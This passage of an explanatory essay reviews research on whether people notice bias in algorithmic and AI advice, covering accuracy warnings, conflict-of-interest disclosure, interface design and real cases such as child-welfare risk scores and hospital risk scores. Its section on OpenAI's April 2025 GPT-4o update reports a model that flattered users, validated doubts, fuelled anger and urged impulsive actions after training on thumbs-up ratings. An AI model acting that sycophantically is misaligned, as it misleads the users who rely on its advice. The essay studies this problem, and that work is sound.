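|---|---|---|
| Users, about chatbots in general | 70% | 70% |
| Users, about their own conversation | 30% | 28% |
| Other people reading the same conversations | 65% | 15% |

In this invented example, most users know that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, but they can hardly recognise it in their own case, since only two percentage points separate correct reports from false alarms. Readers of the same text do far better, so the signs were visible, and the users must have missed them because they were involved in the conversation. If the readers had done no better, the likelier explanation would be that a single conversation doesn't contain enough evidence, as with ChatGPT's suggested donations.

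The existing studies supply only parts of this table. Cheng and colleagues asked about objectivity, and Maier and colleagues asked about agreement but not about excessive agreement. Bo and colleagues asked about differences between two chatbots, which a student could notice without recognising either as sycophantic. Researchers could also ask participants what the chatbot would have told them if they had argued the opposite, and then check by putting the opposite case to it. Participants who expect the chatbot to keep its opinion when it would switch sides have mistaken its agreement for an independent opinion.

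## Do warnings, disclosures or a different interface help?

People rarely discover a bias in advice by themselves, but someone who knows about it could tell them. How much this helps depends on what they are told. In the earlier example of a crowd of 2,000 people, suppose a program estimates 1,400.

| Message | What the guesser can do | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "This program can be wrong" | Look at the photograph again | Whether this estimate is wrong, and in which direction |
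| "Its estimates are typically 30% off" | Compare that with her own record and decide whose number to trust more | Whether the crowd is nearer 1,080 (1,400 / 1.3) or 2,000 (1,400 / 0.7) |
| "It counts too low because it misses people under trees" | Raise the estimate, and look under the trees | How much to add |

People can correct an algorithm's estimate by arithmetic only if they know both the direction and the size of the error, and few real warnings or disclosures give both. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives neither. A "Sponsored" label gives people a reason for suspicion and suggests the direction of the error, but not its size.

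People respond to information about how good an adviser is. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Information suggesting the quality of the advice was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave it, so a stated error rate should make some difference.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

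Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, added messages about the AI's accuracy to their mock diagnosis task. People in this task classify tissue samples by a simple colour rule, with recommendations from an AI that mislabels every sample of one kind. In the first of three experiments, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%.

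The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people from Prolific, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third also had a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and group | People | First phase (AI on) | Second phase (AI off) |
|---|---|---|---|
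| 1, "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1, no figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2, warned | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2, not warned | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3, warned | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3, not warned | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the message had a statistically significant but modest effect. It accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors (partial eta squared of 0.043 and 0.039), because individuals differed so much.

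Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. Their evidence is thin, since the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the phase with the AI. Once the AI was turned off, the three groups no longer differed significantly. Vicente and Matute also cite Kim and Song (2023), who found that both wordings lowered trust, neither more than the other.

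In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still made people less likely to copy the AI's error afterwards, because the warned group then did about as well as people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did significantly worse. But the warned group's 15% was halfway between the other two groups' 6% and 24%, and it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's result either.

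The second and third experiments used the same warning and the same biased AI, so their results can reasonably be combined. A weighted average, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, suggests that the warning cut errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and by about 12 points afterwards (5 to 18). The warning therefore probably helps a little, but warned people in the third experiment still made eight times as many of these errors as people without the AI.

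In the second experiment, the warning also made people more likely to say they had detected errors by the AI (93% of warned participants, compared with 82% of the others). But awareness of errors did not protect people from following them. In the first experiment, the students who had seen no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% on average, yet they followed its mistakes most often.

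The warnings had no visible downside, since all groups did equally well on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. But those samples were so easy that hardly anyone would have rejected a correct label. In a harder task, a warning could make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which an explicit warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

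Similar warnings did not help people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant. One likely reason is that a warning only helps people who can check the advice against something. The mock clinicians could use a colour rule, but someone writing about standardised tests has no rule that shows which arguments the assistant left out.

### Disclosing the adviser's interest

Professionals such as doctors and financial advisers often have to disclose a conflict of interest, which tells the client why the advice might be biased and usually in which direction. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that disclosure can leave the client worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

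In the experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group with advisers of the second kind, a line in large type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid.

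| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's miss | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made advisers inflate their suggestions by another $4.00, but estimators discounted the advice by only about another $2.70. Cain and colleagues think advisers felt less guilty once they had warned the estimators, and also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

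To discount the advice correctly, an estimator would have to know how much the money tempted the adviser, how honest the adviser was and how much the temptation distorted the advice. Cain adds that most people think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, although the bias is often unintentional. They therefore underestimate how far off an honest adviser's advice can be. A number also still has some influence on people's judgment after they learn that it is worthless.

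The disclosed group's average estimate was almost exactly right, but its individual estimates were the furthest off. Disclosure seems to have reduced the error people shared while making their guesses more scattered. The jars were also an awkward test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and discounting it could make a guess worse.

Cain acknowledges this problem and describes a second experiment that avoids it, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers suggested an average of about $204,000 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when it was disclosed. This time, disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly more. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) also finds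 that disclosure can make advice more biased through moral licence and strategic exaggeration.

Stating the direction of the bias doesn't always help either. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Each student read one of four warnings, which said that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, that it was random, or that it might be slanted. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings had a detectable effect. But only about 14 students saw each combination of suggestion and warning, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

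DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, by contrast, resisted ChatGPT more after reading that it was biased against their party. Unlike a student who doesn't know the population of the United States, they had a belief to defend.

Disclosure works better in some settings. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three studies in which disclosure made advice less biased. In Koch and Schmidt (2010), estimators got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. In Church and Kuang (2009), investors could punish bad advice. In Sah (2019), advisers had a norm of putting clients first.

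Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these studies often gave answers they knew to be false, whereas a doctor who consults for a drug company usually believes in the drug. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection applies well to software, whose advice can be biased without anyone lying.

Disclosure may also work by changing what advisers do beforehand. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure could help when advisers were able to avoid conflicts of interest altogether. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which also used coin jars, suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

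Disclosure can do harm even when it doesn't change the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interest. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. Disclosure harmed these advisers' relationships with their clients, an effect Sah and Feiler call a "disclosure penalty".

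Only part of this applies to software. Labelling a shopping program's recommendations won't itself make the program exaggerate, although the company that runs it could adjust it to make up for lost sales. Users may also feel less obliged to please a program than a doctor. But they would find it just as hard to work out how much to discount the advice.

### A recommendation can lower the evidence people require

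A warning is meant to change how people treat a recommendation they can still see. The interface could instead help people examine the evidence without recommending an answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested this approach with 290 people in Britain. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

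Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. A hit means saying yes when the theme is there, and a false alarm here means saying yes when it isn't. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(90%) is 1.28 and Z(10%) is −1.28. A person with higher sensitivity is better at telling the two cases apart, and a person with a higher threshold needs more evidence before she says yes. The table gives an invented example with 100 sets that contain the theme and 100 that don't.

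| | Hits | False alarms | Right overall | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 70 | 10 | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Ready person | 90 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

These two people would score the same in a study that measured only accuracy. But if saying yes means accusing someone of a crime, the second person makes three times as many false accusations.

Benk and Miller compared five groups. One worked without AI. Three saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and one also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

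Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups with a recommendation had lower thresholds than people without AI. The difference was 0.19 for the recommendation alone, 0.34 with the explanation and 0.21 with the tools. Without a recommendation, the difference was 0.09, which was not significant, though the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 could be due to chance. The threshold was lowest in the group with the explanation, which might have been expected to make people more critical.

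Whether a lower threshold improves accuracy depends partly on how common real matches are. People without AI were very cautious, with an estimated threshold of 1.16. If their sensitivity was 1.5, lowering the threshold by 0.19 would raise hits from 34% to 41% and false alarms from 3% to 4%. That would improve accuracy if half the sets contained the theme. But among 1,000 files with ten real matches, it would add less than one correct match and about 15 false alarms.

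Benk and Miller's figures also combine the sets where the AI said yes with those where it said no. If the AI said yes more often than cautious people do, following it would lower their measured threshold even if they judged the evidence the same way. To connect the result with biased advice, researchers would have to measure the threshold separately for the cases the AI favours. They might find, for example, that recruiters need less evidence for the applicants a program recommends than for the others.

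Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their "experts" were lay participants who knew more about the task, and they had higher sensitivity but about the same threshold overall. Testing whether knowledge protects people from the influence of a recommendation would require comparing the drop in threshold between people who know more and people who know less.

The main drawback of leaving out the recommendation was that people took longer to decide. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, and they were no more accurate.

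### When rejecting a suggestion takes extra work

An interface can also influence people by changing how much effort it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and decided whether the AI's figure was correct. Half had to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

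People who had to enter the figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was no lower (68% compared with 66%, a difference that disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics). In signal detection terms, they needed more evidence before rejecting a suggestion but weren't clearly worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Rejecting fewer suggestions would still be worse in a hospital where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check. Beck and colleagues suggest asking one group to find the errors and another to correct them.

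Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with a less favourable view caught more of the wrong suggestions. They also rejected more correct ones, but they were more accurate overall.

That balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured performance on seven tables, and the AI was wrong on four of them, which favours people inclined to reject its suggestions. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 30% of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 20%. With four wrong suggestions in seven, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast is right 78% of the time. A firm that picked sceptical reviewers for a program that is rarely wrong might lose accuracy.

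A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect on accuracy, and it made no clear difference whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Knowledge of the subject mattered a great deal. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The AI's suggestion for BlackBerry's table was correct, but only someone with specialist knowledge could tell, and 79% of people rejected it.

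### Deciding before seeing the advice

An interface can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such features "cognitive forcing functions" and report that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

Experiments with other aims suggest that answering before seeing the advice does not fully protect people. The dot-guessers without extra information and Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, yet their first answers still drifted towards the algorithm's.

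Practising alone beforehand did not protect the mock clinicians, but answering first each time is a different approach. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the task and having half the participants classify each sample before the label appears.

Answering before seeing the advice takes more time, and it can make people use good advice too little. Suppose a woman's first guess at the size of a crowd is 300 too high and a good program's estimate is 30 too high. If she adopts the program's number, she is off by 30, but if she moves only the usual third of the way towards it, she is off by 210.

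## Who finds the bias in systems already in use?

In an experiment, researchers know which way the advice is skewed because they skewed it themselves, but outside the laboratory someone has to find the bias first. In four well-documented cases, the people who found a flaw or worked around it could compare the advice with something that others didn't have.

| System | Who found or worked around the flaw | What they could see | Who could not see it |
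|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores for reports of child neglect | Call screeners | The call and the family's records | Anyone who saw only the score |
| Hotel ratings | Guests who had just rated a hotel | The rating they had given | Travellers choosing a hotel |
| ChatGPT in April 2025 | Regular users | How it had answered the week before | New users |
| Risk scores for patients | Researchers with a hospital's data | Scores, costs and illnesses of nearly 50,000 patients | Doctors considering one patient at a time |

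### Screeners who had more than the score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, a program has helped its call screeners decide which reports to send for investigation. The program uses county records to predict how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. It displays the family's highest risk as a score from 1 to 20. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the program flags the call, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

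Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

| Calls | Screened in |
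|---|---|
| All flagged calls | 66% |
| Calls flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score the same or lower | about 30% |

Screeners followed wrong flags less often than right ones, but they still followed the wrong ones more than half the time. They dealt better with scores that were too low. Among calls that should have been flagged, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Errors that large were rare, so the result for them probably rests on few calls.

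The screeners could hear the call and look up the correct history in the county's data system. They had also learned to judge calls before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether newer staff would do as well.

These figures show that screeners partly corrected for the errors, but not that they noticed them. A screener who judged every call from the records alone, without looking at the score, would also seem to have spotted the errors. Screeners did make some use of the program, since they screened in 71% of the calls that deserved a flag after its launch, compared with 58% before. But nothing suggests that any of them identified the fault. The program didn't display the facts behind a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have found the fault if it had.

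The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard because they partly reflect later information, such as a change in who was thought to have harmed the child. If an investigation turned up facts that raised a family's recalculated score, the screener who had ordered the investigation would get credit for spotting an error in a score that was reasonable at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

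Among investigated families with scores of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that screeners chose well among the calls they sent on, but it can't show how many children they missed, because feedback is one-sided here too.

A steady bias would have been harder to work around than this fault, because the false zeros affected only some families and the correct records contradicted them. If the program instead gave poor families scores that were too high because people who use public services leave longer records, a screener who checked those records would find a long file that seemed to confirm the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners treated flag-worthy calls from poorer neighbourhoods differently, but that finding is about bias in the screeners' decisions, not in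 the program's scores.

### Guests who knew what rating they had given

In *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three websites. One site's system produced ratings up to 37% higher than the others', particularly for low-to-medium-quality hotels. The researchers also analysed reviews by 162 users who had discovered this bias on their own.

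A guest who has just rated a hotel knows what went into the system and can compare it with what comes out. To see how much this helps, suppose a site asks for ratings from 0 to 10 but converts them by an invented rule:

displayed rating = 2.5 + 0.75 × rating given

A guest who rates a bad hotel 4 sees a score of 5.5, an increase of 38%. A guest who rates a good hotel 8 sees 8.5, an increase of only 6%, and a 10 stays a 10. The inflation is therefore much easier for unhappy guests to notice than for happy ones. A traveller who later reads the 5.5 has no sign that it was inflated, although she is the one who might book a bad room because of it.

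Hotel guests know what rating they gave, whereas the dot-guessers couldn't tell whether they or the algorithm had caused the gap between their numbers. Some of the 162 users also tried to work out the site's method, correct the bias and warn others, using their reviews to discuss the rating system instead of the hotel. But Eslami and colleagues selected these users because they had found the bias, so we can't tell from the study what share of guests did.

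Users can also spot a flaw in the rating form, which people who only read the ratings never see. InsideHook's *Does One of the Biggest Travel Booking Sites Inflate Its Ratings?* describes a Reddit user who posted a screenshot of Booking.com's form and pointed out a quirk that may keep guests from marking a terrible hotel as terrible.

People well placed to find a bias may also have reasons to keep quiet about it. *User Attitudes* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019), a later study of a review platform, found that users questioned or defended the algorithm depending on how much they used the platform and what they gained from it. For example, a hotel owner would presumably be reluctant to complain about a rating that was too high.

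Users could detect bias better by pooling the answers they receive. Detecting a moderate difference between groups may take several hundred cases, which no single user has but an organised audit could collect. The audit would need to include ordinary answers as well as suspicious ones. Suppose a chatbot recommends cautious saving to 400 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, so it treats them equally. If half of these women find the advice suspicious and report it, but only a tenth of the men do, the organisers will receive 200 reports from women and 40 from men, and would wrongly see a fivefold bias. To avoid this, they could ask all participants to send the same request and submit whatever answer they get.

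### Recommendation lists and what they leave out

Users of a film or music service can't as easily compare what they see with what they put in. A service that favours blockbusters may still recommend films they enjoy, and they don't see the obscure films it leaves out.

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys research on recommendation lists that software adjusts to fit a target, usually the user's own past choices. For example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films would get roughly seven romances in a list of ten. Researchers can also use this method to recommend fewer popular items. Only five of the 53 papers in the survey tested such lists on people, and three of those five bear on whether users notice the difference.

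| Study | Participants | Lists | Did people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | 500 | Films, with more low-budget and less popular titles | Only when an explanation pointed out the improvement |
| Lesota and colleagues | 56 | Five music lists each, from different algorithms | Generally yes, when the question compared a list's popularity with their own taste |
| Ungruh and colleagues | 40 | Music, for Spotify users | With one of two methods of adjustment |

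The largest study suggests that people don't notice by themselves when a list becomes fairer, although noticing an improvement is not quite the same as noticing a bias. People who read the explanation may have reported greater fairness simply because they believed it. Researchers could test this by attaching the same explanation to an unchanged list, where any reports of greater fairness would be false alarms.

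Lesota and colleagues' result is the hardest to interpret, because Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe it in two ways. They quote its finding that users "generally do perceive significant differences" in popularity bias, but elsewhere they group it with the film study as evidence that people need a label. The quotation is the better guide to the result. But Lesota and colleagues asked participants to assess popularity, and a person choosing music at home has no such prompt.

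Clicks may not reveal the bias. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found one experiment on a working service, in which lists with less popular items got no fewer clicks than ordinary lists. A company that judged its lists by clicks would have had no reason to suspect that either version was skewed.

### The ChatGPT update that users recognised within days

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a rare case in which many people quickly noticed sycophancy. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

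| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Saturday and Sunday | OpenAI monitored early use and feedback |
| Late on Sunday | It changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) also reports that people began to notice the excessive praise by the weekend, and shows a complaint posted on the social network X that Sunday.

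These users had an advantage over most participants in experiments because they knew how ChatGPT had answered a few days earlier. If OpenAI had spread the same change over ten weekly updates, each week's answers would have looked much like the previous week's.

There were also a great many users, 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. If only one in 100,000 had noticed and complained publicly, there would have been 5,000 complaints. The speed of the discovery is therefore weak evidence of how likely any one user was to notice. OpenAI's accounts don't give the number of complaints. They also deserve some caution because they are the company's own versions of events, although OpenAI is frank about its mistakes in them.

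Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they hadn't clearly identified the problem and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

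The trial with users was a poor check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much the same signal used in training. The update had added a reward for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, and OpenAI believes this probably made the model more agreeable. If people reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree will do well in such a trial. Average ratings can also hide complaints. If 600 of 10,000 users rate the new version higher and 100 are repelled by its praise, the average may still rise.

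OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and could block a release because of testers' doubts, even when the figures look good. The second change matters more for biases that nobody has thought to test for.

### Researchers who compared cost with illness

When a bias builds up from many ordinary decisions, users may never notice a change. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a bias in a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

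The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed care. Need is hard to measure, so the developer trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, which insurers record precisely. Sicker people usually cost more, but American health care spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty can make it harder to see a doctor even with insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research on distrust and on how doctors treat black patients. Because the program correctly predicts lower costs for black patients, it scores them as less in need of help than equally sick white patients, even though it doesn't use race as an input.

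Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because they had an unusual combination of data from a large teaching hospital, which included the program's inputs, its scores, and the patients' later costs and health. The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the following year, middle score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
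| Average cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The program treated the two groups almost equally when judged by cost. The bias appeared only in the last row, where black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At that score, the program automatically selected patients for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally sick in both groups. This raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

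Doctors could hardly have discovered this from single cases. Suppose a white patient and a black patient each have four chronic illnesses, and the program predicts that the white patient will cost $9,000 and the black patient $7,200. If their bills a year later match those predictions exactly, a doctor who checks them will conclude that the program is excellent. In most of the earlier experiments with feedback, people could see the error by comparing the advice with the right answer, but here the actual bills contained the same bias as the predictions. A doctor could have looked at illness instead, but individual patients vary so much that a difference of one illness between two of them means little.

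The hospital's doctors had a chance to correct the scores. For patients above the 55th percentile, the system showed doctors health records and asked them to consider enrolment in a program for extra help. About 1.3% of the patients in the data entered the program, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with simulated groups of the same size.

| How to choose the patients | Share who are black |
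|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Those with the most predicted illnesses among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Those with the most predicted illnesses, whatever their score | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between the first two rows is about 12 of some 1,300 enrolments and could be due to chance (p = 0.83). Doctors also didn't have full control, since eligibility rules affected who could join. The third row shows how much better doctors might have done with the same scores if they had consistently picked the sickest patients.

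Like the screeners in Allegheny County, these doctors had records as well as a score. But the screeners could find a fact in the file that the score didn't account for, while the doctors would have had to notice that the program was predicting the wrong outcome.

More data would not have helped an auditor who checked only how well the program predicted cost. The manufacturer had records for 3.7 million patients. An earlier Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used programs also judged them by how well they predicted cost. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it looked at illness in its own data and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the manufacturer and the researchers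 planned to build on it.

### How many biases does nobody find?

All four cases became known because someone found the flaw, so they can't show how often people fail to notice one. Conspicuous biases are also more likely to be documented, such as when an answer changed overnight or a number contradicted one the user had just typed.

A count of published studies leaves out any algorithm that no researcher has examined, whether it is fair or not. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a systematic review, found 58 relevant articles among 11,500 search results. Only 17 of them examined how an algorithm affected disparities, and the rest dealt with ways to reduce disparities.

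Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they estimate the total from two separate catches:

estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) / number in both

If users report 20 biases in a set of programs, auditors report 15, and five appear on both lists, they have found 30 between them. The formula gives a total of 20 × 15 / 5 = 60, so another 30 would remain hidden. But the formula assumes that every bias is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. If users and auditors both tend to find the most obvious biases, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if users mainly find sudden changes while auditors mainly find differences between groups. The estimate also leaves out any bias that neither could ever see, such as one for which nobody has recorded the right outcome.
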